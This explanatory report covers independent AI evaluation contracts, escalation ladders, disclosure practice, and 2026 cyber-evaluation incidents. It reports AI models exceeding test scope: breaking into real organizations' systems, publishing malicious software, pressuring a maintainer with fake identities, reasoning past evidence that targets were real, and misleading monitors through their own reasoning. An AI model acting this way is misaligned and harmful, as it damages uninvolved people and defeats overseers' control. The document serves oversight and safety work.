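Apollo also agreed to publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find a log that shows it, Apollo can't report it. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

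OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. But employees often know about problems that nobody has written down, and talking to them is one of the main benefits of working on site. The rule is also likely to matter most when records are poor, because that is when an evaluator most needs to rely on what people say.

METR's agreement covers a narrower area but gives it more freedom. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including behavior the company's own tests may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behavior such as deception.

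Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that the developer has tried to buy should disclose that in its reports.

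Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many AI safety researchers thought the new program fell far short of that. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's promise.

The wording of the announcements supports them. OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, and Apollo describes its project as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. But Apollo's terms on redaction improve on those of the summer investigation, which did not rule out removing a finding because it was unfavorable.

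### What outside rules require

Developers and evaluators negotiated all of these terms voluntarily. Several outside rules now call for independent evaluation or audits but specify little about what the contract must contain.

| Rule | Whom it applies to | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions | Evaluators and developers that choose to follow them | Full editorial control for the evaluator, disclosure and management of conflicts, no significant commercial ties, and no payment that depends on the outcome |
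| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Developers that sign the code | Model evaluations by adequately qualified, independent external evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A published account of how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and an independent audit every year |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies that signed it | A partnership with independent external auditors or evaluators |

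The Forum, an association of organizations that evaluate AI, sets the most specific conditions on independence, but it can't enforce them against a developer. It is debatable whether METR had full editorial control at OpenAI in the summer. METR wrote the report and chose its conclusions, but OpenAI could remove almost any fact that supported them. A contract that promises editorial control should therefore define the developer's right to redact in the same clause.

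The European code and the Illinois law involve different kinds of work. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Appendix 3.5 covers model evaluations, which evaluators can often do remotely. The annual audit in Illinois checks whether a developer has complied with the relevant section of the law, including its duty to publish a safety framework. An auditor could do this without testing a model, and even thorough testing might not show whether the company follows its framework. Neither provision, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, guarantees outsiders employee-like access or the right to publish a detailed report.

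The nearest deadline is in the White House accord, under which six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). OpenAI presents its four November agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. An auditor who signs in December may have to agree to a scope before knowing which standards to apply, and should ask for a clause that allows both sides to renegotiate the scope, fee and access rights once the standards appear.

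## What to do when a limit blocks the test

An auditor who knows that new standards are coming can sign a contract in December and plan to renegotiate its limits in January. Other limits block a test without warning, and the right response depends on what the tester has encountered.

| Situation | What the tester does | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The test reaches something out of scope | Stops, preserves the evidence and reports it | The system's owner, and anyone whose data it holds |
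| The tester needs more access or time | Keeps to the old limits and asks for a written amendment | Everyone whose system, data or promise would change |
| The developer refuses access | Asks for the reason, appeals if the agreement allows it, and reports the gap | The developer, although the evaluator decides what it can still conclude |
| The developer will not fix a serious danger | Takes the finding to someone with more authority | A senior safety employee, then the board, and in extreme cases a government |

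### Day 6 of the hospital's test

On Monday, February 1, 2027, the sixth day of the test, a tester signs in as an invented patient and asks the hospital's assistant about her next appointment. The reply contains a name that is not among the 200 invented ones. The log shows that the assistant sent its request to the appointments company's live scheduling system, which is out of scope, instead of to the test copy.

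The tester stops there. A second request would confirm the connection, but it could also expose a second patient, and the log is proof enough. The other two testers also stop and switch off the software that sends prompts for them. The NIST manual often lets testers keep working on unaffected systems. But here any question, even one about chest pain, might lead the assistant to consult the live system, so nobody can say which work is unaffected until an engineer cuts the connection.

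The firm then preserves the evidence it already has without collecting more. It copies the prompt, the assistant's request and the reply into a restricted folder, and notes who saw the patient's name. Deleting everything immediately would protect the patient's privacy but make the cause harder to find. The firm can instead give a copy to the appointments company, which already holds the patient's record, and then delete its own.

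The tester phones the assistant's manager, since an email might go unread for hours. The manager has an engineer cut the connection and then calls the appointments company's security desk. The company works out whose record it was and, if the patient belongs to one of the independent clinics, tells that clinic. The hospital's privacy officer decides whether the law requires a formal notice. The developer and the cloud host only need to know that the test has paused.

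If the connection was open all of the past week, the testers may have caused worse harm than the leaked name, because they spent part of that time trying to change records and could have canceled real appointments. The firm searches its log for every request that went to the live system and sends the list to the appointments company, which can repair any damage. The firm couldn't make this list if it had kept only screenshots of successful attacks.

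By the end of the day, the incident record might look like this:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Event | At 10:42 a.m. the assistant displayed one appointment from the live scheduling system; all testers had stopped by 10:44 |
| Likely cause | A leftover setting pointed to the live system, where the invented patient's record number belongs to a real person |
| Exposure | One name and one appointment time, which one tester saw |
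| Earlier contact | Two requests between January 25 and 29; both read records and neither changed anything |
| Calls | Assistant's manager, 10:46; appointments company, 10:55; privacy officer, 11:10 |
| Status | Engineer cut the connection at 11:30; questions about medical advice resumed at 1 p.m. with the manager's written approval |

The scope document allows no updates during the test, so the record also has to mention the changed setting. Otherwise, someone comparing results from before and after February 1 would assume the assistant had stayed the same.

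### Amending the scope

The hospital now has a good reason to test the live system, since its patients will use that system after launch. But although the assistant's manager can stop the test alone, widening it requires a written amendment and new consent from several parties.

| Party | What it signs for |
|---|---|
| Appointments company | Tests of its live system, using two invented patients that it creates there |
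| Hospital group | The wider scope, and the chance that one of its own patients' records appears |
| Independent clinics | The same chance for their patients, as far as privacy law lets them agree |
| Developer | A longer exemption for the test account, which otherwise ends at 5 p.m. on February 5 |
| Cloud host | The extra dates |
| Security firm | New limits: February 8 and 9, from 7 to 9 p.m., at most 200 of its remaining prompts, and an immediate stop if a real record appears |

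The clinics will probably take longest to sign. If one refuses, the appointments company could block the test accounts from that clinic's records, which would make the test safer but less realistic. Until everyone has signed, the original scope stays in force and the firm continues testing medical advice. The amendment should have a date and name the lines it replaces, so that a later reader can tell which rules applied on which day.

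A request for only more time works the same way but usually needs fewer signatures. Charnock and colleagues note that in a review of fixed length, a hard deadline can discourage evaluators from following up an unexpected finding. OpenAI agreed to extend METR's stay from two days to six, but an evaluator can't count on that. Charnock and colleagues also warn that requests for access can hold up a review while the developer considers them, and that granting them too quickly may expose sensitive systems before anyone has protected them. The original contract can reduce the delay by naming the person who answers requests and giving them, say, one working day to respond. It can also exclude days spent waiting from the time allowed for the test.

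Suppose the appointments company refuses because a test might disrupt bookings at the clinics. The firm's final report could then read:

> On February 1, the assistant displayed one appointment from the live scheduling system, which was out of scope. The invented patient's record number matched a real one, so this does not show whether one real patient could see another's appointment. On February 3, the appointments company declined to allow tests of the live system, so the firm does not know whether patients could read or change each other's appointments there. Its attempts to read or change them on the test copy failed, but the live system has different data and settings.

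This passage belongs in the summary, because the chief medical officer has to make a decision by March 1 and might not read further. The officer can't treat the live system as tested, though the refusal isn't evidence that it is unsafe. The hospital could launch the assistant without access to appointments, or ask the appointments company to run the test itself and share the results.

### When a developer refuses access

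The hospital's firm at least knows what it was unable to test, but an evaluator working inside a developer may not know what a missing log contains or whether it matters. The evaluator should therefore request the log in writing, say which question it would help answer, and ask for a reason if the developer refuses. Some reasons allow a compromise. A developer that fears a leak may let the evaluator read the log on a company laptop, and one that considers the request out of scope may agree to an amendment.

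Transluce has published a procedure for handling disagreements over access limits at OpenAI, where its six-week pilot begins in early December 2026. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If they disagree, Transluce first raises the issue with its contact at OpenAI. It can then be escalated to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and provides independent oversight. If that route fails, Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

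The committee will also get Transluce's full, unredacted findings, including results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which Transluce has agreed not to publish. If a refusal by OpenAI kept Transluce from examining one of those models properly, the public might learn about the refusal, but only the committee could see what Transluce still managed to find.

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI had led to a public dispute by December 4. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at an organization called Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive result. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterization.

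The published terms left room for this disagreement. In the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI lists four claims for Apollo to assess in two stages, including whether models have tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. For the first stage, OpenAI promises access to "selected" models and training checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), but doesn't specify who selects them or how many there will be. Apollo announced that it would work under "scoped rules of access". The private contract may be more precise, but if the public scope had named the checkpoints, outsiders could have judged who was right.

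Apollo can keep asking, report on what it could see, or leave. Leaving would deprive the public of whatever Apollo could still learn, but staying would let OpenAI point to an outside assessment that may not have answered its main questions. Staying is more defensible because Apollo has the right to explain the limits of its work. Evaluators would find this choice easier if they decided before signing which refusals would make them withdraw.

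### When a developer will not fix a serious danger

Even an evaluator with all the access it wants may find something alarming and see the developer do nothing about it. METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic apparently had no formal procedure for this. Anthropic fixed one bug, which had left some agents' activity unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR found it. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, METR's public report doesn't describe what would have happened if Anthropic had declined to fix it. An informal arrangement is easy for a developer to accept and works well as long as both sides agree about what is serious.

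When an evaluator and a company disagree, Charnock and colleagues propose a three-step escalation ladder. The evaluator first takes the finding to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is formally accountable for the company's response. This moves the problem away from the team whose work the evaluator is criticizing, and it fits easily into how companies already operate. But that employee may have reasons to play down bad news, or may lack the authority to delay an expensive project. The employee also needs to be willing to stop work. In June 2026, OpenAI let a test continue despite a warning, as a later section describes.

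The next place to take the problem is the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It can overrule management only if it is independent and has the power to compel action. Someone also has to define which problems are serious enough to reach it, a question that Charnock and colleagues leave open. Evaluators on a short visit may not find out that the developer ignored them until they return.

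As a last resort, the evaluator would send a government body a separate, largely unredacted report on dangers such as an imminent threat to safety or a possible violation of the law. The agreement would specify beforehand which agency receives the report, what would justify sending it and what the evaluator must still leave out. A government may be able to investigate and order repairs even if the developer disputes the finding. The main argument against this step is that it exposes developers to legal and regulatory trouble, so they may stop inviting evaluators.

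Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers adopt the first two steps now and add government escalation as embedded assessments mature. That order is realistic while developers can refuse to take part. But it leaves a gap in the most dangerous cases, because a board that agrees with management can stop a concern from going further. Developers who reject a general right to go to the government might still accept one limited to a few listed dangers.

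The contract also needs a time limit after which a finding counts as unresolved, or a developer could keep it under review for months. It could give the safety employee two working days to respond to an urgent finding and the board a week, after which the evaluator may take the next step without asking. To add public pressure, Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators list unaddressed recommendations in quarterly reports and developers explain any rejections. If criminals could exploit a weakness, the evaluator should escalate it privately before publishing the details.

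### Protection for whistleblowers

An evaluator may conclude that everyone in the escalation chain has failed, including their own employer. Charnock and colleagues want such a person to be able to report a serious danger or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or the evaluation organization. The evaluator would only need to hold the concern reasonably, so someone who made an honest mistake would still be protected. The assessment agreement would preserve existing whistleblowing rights, exempt these reports from its confidentiality rules, and forbid retaliation.

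Developers can object that this adds to their legal risk and that it is hard to define which information an evaluator may pass on. They may also want advance notice to protect trade secrets, but notice can delay or discourage a warning. An exception that covers reports to regulators and the police, but not to the press, would address much of the concern about secrets.

Evaluators should not assume that existing protections cover them. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of large AI developers but may not cover someone employed by another organization. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI asks people to report possible misconduct, including improper access to systems and mishandling of restricted data. The policy refers to the conduct OpenAI expects of its personnel and mentions a separate code for suppliers. An embedded evaluator should ask OpenAI in writing, before there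 is anything to report, whether the policy applies to outside assessors.

### Coordinated disclosure

Independent researchers and bounty hunters have no contract that gives them access to a developer's board. They usually use coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately, give the company time to fix it and then publish. If the company doesn't reply, they can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts companies on researchers' behalf.

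A deadline for publication gives the company a reason to act. The 2024 safe harbor proposal suggested that researchers usually keep details confidential for 90 days, and CERT normally publishes after about 45 days, even if there is no fix. Bounty hunters often give up this leverage for the chance of a reward, as they do under Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules.

Deadlines are less effective for weaknesses that no one knows how to fix. A researcher who finds that a model often dismisses chest pain can wait 90 days and see only a small improvement. Publishing is still useful, because a hospital can then decide not to use the model for medical advice. If the prompts would help someone do harm, the researcher can report how often the model failed without printing them.

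The same weakness may affect several developers' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could plausibly share the weakness. The researcher therefore has to notify each company separately. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields and use different categories. Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organizations, and only three let researchers remain anonymous.

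In response, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source system that accepts reports of any kind of flaw. The researcher first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the researcher to the proper authorities and doesn't pass the report on. Other reports have six required fields and up to 30 in all. The researcher can download the finished report and send it personally, or have the system send it to selected developers, security agencies and databases.

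Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations about the FLARE-AI reporting form. Some of the security researchers among them tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. They ran into ambiguous terms, questions with no "unknown" option, and no place to explain an uploaded file, and the team fixed these problems. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or helps companies deal with them faster, and leaves that to future work.

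Sending one report to many recipients means more people learn about an unrepaired flaw, and any of them could leak it. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, which protects against a break-in at FLARE-AI but not at a recipient. A bounty hunter could also break the first company's confidentiality rules by notifying the others. Before doing so, the hunter should ask the first company for permission in writing. If it refuses, the hunter may have to choose between the reward and warning the other companies, and should get advice before breaking an agreement.

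### Strict limits and testers' discretion

Criminals don't wait for authorization, so in the hospital example an attacker would have kept sending requests on February 1 and might have learned what the firm never found out about the live system. Strict limits can also hide problems at developers. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and "adjust scope as issues emerge", so that they don't just confirm what the company chose to measure. METR's work at Anthropic offers some support, since METR judged that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems.

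The argument against giving testers discretion is that each small extension can seem reasonable at the time. A tester might open one more log, then the system that produced it, then a customer's files, without anyone deciding to allow the whole sequence. An AI agent may also exceed the limits without the tester choosing to. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in outside evaluations. Company laptops and activity logs can help a developer notice when an evaluator exceeds the limits, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, but they do little to protect a third party whose computers the test has already reached.

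The rules can avoid most of this conflict by giving evaluators more freedom to change their questions than to move to other systems. An evaluator with permission to examine a developer's monitoring should be free to ask new questions, try new methods and follow a surprising result to related records. If the evaluator goes too far, the harm falls mainly on the developer, which agreed to the review and can object. Moving to a system with another owner puts people at risk who never agreed to the review, so it always requires that owner's consent, however promising the lead.

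Under this rule, testers will still miss some flaws that attackers would find. The hospital's firm can miss fewer by asking, before the test begins, which neighboring systems it will most likely need. The appointments company could then agree in December to a short evening test of its live system that would start only if the assistant's manager and the company's security desk both approved it that day. The clinics and the developer would also sign in advance, so on February 1 the firm would need to make two phone calls instead of spending a week collecting signatures.

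## Tests that reached outsiders because the scope was misunderstood

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security exercises that should have been simulations. The company took months to discover this, whereas the hospital's testers knew within minutes that they had reached a live system.

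Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for developers, had built the exercises. Each was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic ran them without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released products.

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

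### Three versions of the scope

The two companies' understanding of the test, the prompt and the network each set a different scope.

Anthropic believed the exercises had no internet connection. They did, and Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but it also describes a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about. In a misunderstanding, the two companies would have had different ideas of the correct setup, whereas in a misconfiguration they may have agreed on the setup and somebody got it wrong. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as unintentional, but also promises a clearer process for agreeing on each exercise's setup with customers, so there may have been both. Outsiders can't tell whether any document required a closed network, because neither company is known to have published the written terms.

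The prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Irregular says that the instructions for one exercise gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, because giving a model a starting address does not forbid it to go elsewhere.

Telling the models they had no internet access was harmful because the network was open. It gave them a reason to treat any real website they found as part of the exercise. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing company website would not have proved that the company was real.

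### What the three models did

Irregular invented a company for one exercise and checked that the name was free, but missed a little-known website that already used it. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to complete the task against the simulated company, then found the real one and broke into it. It obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

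Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry to trick the fictional company into installing it. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, before the registry removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new software, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems. Early on, Mythos 5 had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it could access was simulated and never seriously reconsidered.

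An internal research model lost its target partway through an exercise because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The model searched for other targets, scanned about 9,000, and broke into one company's application. It stopped after later identifying the company as real and unrelated to the exercise.

The research model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop. Anthropic said in July that this was consistent with newer models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident. Three cases can't establish a trend because each model had a different task, different evidence and different opportunities to do harm. One run can also turn out well by luck. When Anthropic later replayed the run from the point where the research model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

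Newer models didn't improve steadily in Anthropic's later simulations either. In exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22 percent of runs, and the newer Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent. The rate was 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, both released after Mythos 5. The software running these simulations tried to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary exercise.

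### Finding the intrusions and telling the owners

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents the next day and sent notices to Irregular and the three organizations on July 27. By July 30 it had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

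The weekend's delay mattered because an owner who hasn't noticed a break-in can't change stolen passwords or check for damage. But the delay was short compared with how long the intrusions had already gone undetected, since the earliest of the three dated from April.

While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its review had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work because Anthropic had set it up incorrectly. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

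Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. By September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) It argued that the models had followed the exercise's instructions with a false but arguably reasonable belief about where they were. The models had not broken out of anything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* first reported that they had "escaped", then corrected this.

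The Next Web also emphasized operations, calling the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain because one vendor had built all four exercises. The most damaging criticism of the July view came from Anthropic itself. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, the company admitted that it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs, since its only evidence was the model's own statements. It now saw two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a narrow task.

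The evidence comes mainly from replays, in which Anthropic edited what the models had seen at certain points in the transcripts and ran the models again from there.

Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had done so for about 1 percent. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say so, but no less likely to continue. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

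Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake. It mostly accepted that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. When asked whether it was authorized, it answered yes three times out of four. When asked who had authorized it and whether that covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had no such permission. Adding a record that the company was a long-established business barely changed how often it engaged with the site, from 69 percent of replays to 67 percent. A notice forbidding unauthorized access cut the figure to 23 percent, and nearly all of that engagement was reading without changing anything. A direct note from the test's operator that access was prohibited cut the figure to zero.

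The September view fits this evidence better. A model that had only been deceived should have changed course as it saw more signs, and Mythos 5 did not. But the replays also show how much the missing scope mattered, since one clear sentence about permission stopped Opus 4.7 completely. Replays are an imperfect guide, because the model starts partway through an edited record of someone else's actions, and Anthropic was studying its own products.

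The misalignment doesn't excuse the failure to isolate the environments as planned. Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented all of these incidents. The people whose systems the models entered had never agreed to depend on Claude's judgment.

### What Anthropic and Irregular changed

On August 31, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own cyber evaluations. It had also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

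Outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to isolating the test from the internet by default and verifying this before every evaluation. They must also confirm that the task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task tends to look outside the scope for one. Every prompt must state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and a monitor given the same scope must watch each run. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. Outside evaluations have resumed on these terms.

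Irregular disabled the affected exercise, reviewed its logs and created an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It will also recheck fictional names regularly, since anyone can register a matching domain after the first check.

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week independent investigation, which the two can extend. METR gets wide access to transcripts and may interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. As of early December, METR is not known to have published any findings from the investigation. Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's August risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. For now, the account of why the models behaved as they did comes from Anthropic itself.

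### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes an evaluation in which seven models attacked simulated networks over 122 runs. AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers.

In 10 of those runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations without AISI's authorization. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

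According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, which was more than Anthropic's prompts had done. But it didn't specify what the agents could do on the internet. AISI meant the connection for downloading tools, but the network also allowed the agents to open accounts and contact strangers. Some prompts also contained an error that led agents to conclude the task couldn't be solved within its scope. The error can't be the whole explanation, because other agents misbehaved with correct instructions.

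AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, less capable models. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. This scope creep was unusual because the written permission stayed the same while the models became able to do much more with it.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of July 28, and within about an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They discovered the problem far faster than Anthropic had, though through general security monitoring and not because anyone was watching the evaluation. AISI told OpenAI on August 3 and notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing its report. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

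AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. It also planned a review by METR.

The incident produced a second disagreement about how to interpret the models' behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on October 23 alongside a new report from AISI. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behavior severe. Both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

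If the cause was awareness of being tested, good results in a simulation are weak evidence of what a model would do on the real internet. But in Anthropic's September simulations, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake. A model that suspects a test might therefore behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing seems real. Either way, an evaluator can't rely on a model's good record in simulations to keep a live test within its scope.

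### Meta, and the other customers of one vendor

Irregular tested models for several developers, and the same faulty setup affected more than one of them. On July 29, Irregular notified OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website with the same name as its fictional target. That model had also been told that it had no internet access.

Meta's case became public on August 5, when Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Later that day, Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to a Reuters story in The News.

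Irregular may be right about the cause, but its broader claim that everything "originated from a single evaluation scenario" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each incident involved a different scenario. Models from several developers apparently attacked the company with the unlucky name. Even if those break-ins shared a cause, each was a separate event that could expose or damage the company's data.

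Rigsby's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* reports that Meta promised a full retrospective once its review was complete, but none is known to have appeared. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on August 7 to question the company's containment, its ability to spot unusual activity as it happens, and how it authorizes tests with reduced safeguards. Meta's public statement had blamed the vendor's configuration, but whether to authorize a test with reduced safeguards was Meta's decision, regardless of who ran the test.

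The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded in September that Google had known since July of three cases in which its model entered real companies' systems, and had said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked. That silence is evidence against the disclosures being a publicity stunt to show off powerful models, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Google explained that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. If developers disclose only the cases they consider serious, the public count will be too low.

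The table shows where the scope broke down in each case that the organizations have described in enough detail.

| Test | What the organizers intended | What the prompt said | What the network allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | A simulation with no internet access | No internet access; no limit on where to search | Open internet |
| OpenAI's model at Irregular | A simulation with no internet access | No internet access | Open internet |
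| Meta's model at Irregular | No internet access, according to Meta | Not known | Open internet |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at AISI | Attacks on simulated networks only; internet for downloading tools | Named networks in and out of scope; no rules for using the internet | Open internet |

### Checks before and during a run

The prompt should list the permitted targets and put everything else off limits. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if somebody leaves the network open by mistake, whereas a claim becomes false and may mislead the model.

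An instruction about scope can't be the only barrier. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before the model's next step, but in 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier. These exercises can run to well over a thousand steps.

Somebody therefore has to check that the network matches the written scope. An engineer can try to connect from the test machine to an outside address that the testers own. If the connection succeeds and the scope says it shouldn't, the test doesn't start. When a test does need the internet, the engineer can allow the few sites it requires and confirm that the rest are blocked. The engineer should also check that the target will stay up for the whole run and that the model can quit. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to abandon a broken task, the model used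 it every time, within four steps of finding its target gone.

Anthropic usually checked evaluations by reading a sample of transcripts afterwards, which is a poor way to catch such rare events. With 6 bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including even one. Software has to screen every run as it happens, which is difficult because most behavior in a security exercise looks malicious. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of the models' legitimate attacks. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of runs, so its staff can't investigate every alarm.

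A written list of targets makes monitoring easier, because a connection to anything not on the list is suspicious, however ordinary it looks. The monitor should also judge the model's actions separately from the model's explanation of them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

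Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone, in keeping with a "blameless" style of review. That encourages people to be honest after an accident, but before a test each check needs an owner, or two companies can each assume that the other has done it. A developer and an evaluation firm could divide the work like this:

| Check | When | Who is responsible |
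|---|---|---|
| Approve reduced safeguards and any internet access | Before each evaluation, and again for each new model | A named manager at the developer |
| Compare the prompt with the signed scope | Before the first run and after every change | The developer's test leader |
| Confirm that no real organization uses the fictional names | Before each batch of runs | The evaluation firm's test leader |
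| Try to reach an address outside the scope | Before each batch of runs | An engineer at the evaluation firm; one at the developer repeats it |
| Watch the alarms and stop a run that leaves the scope | Throughout every run | The person on duty at the evaluation firm |
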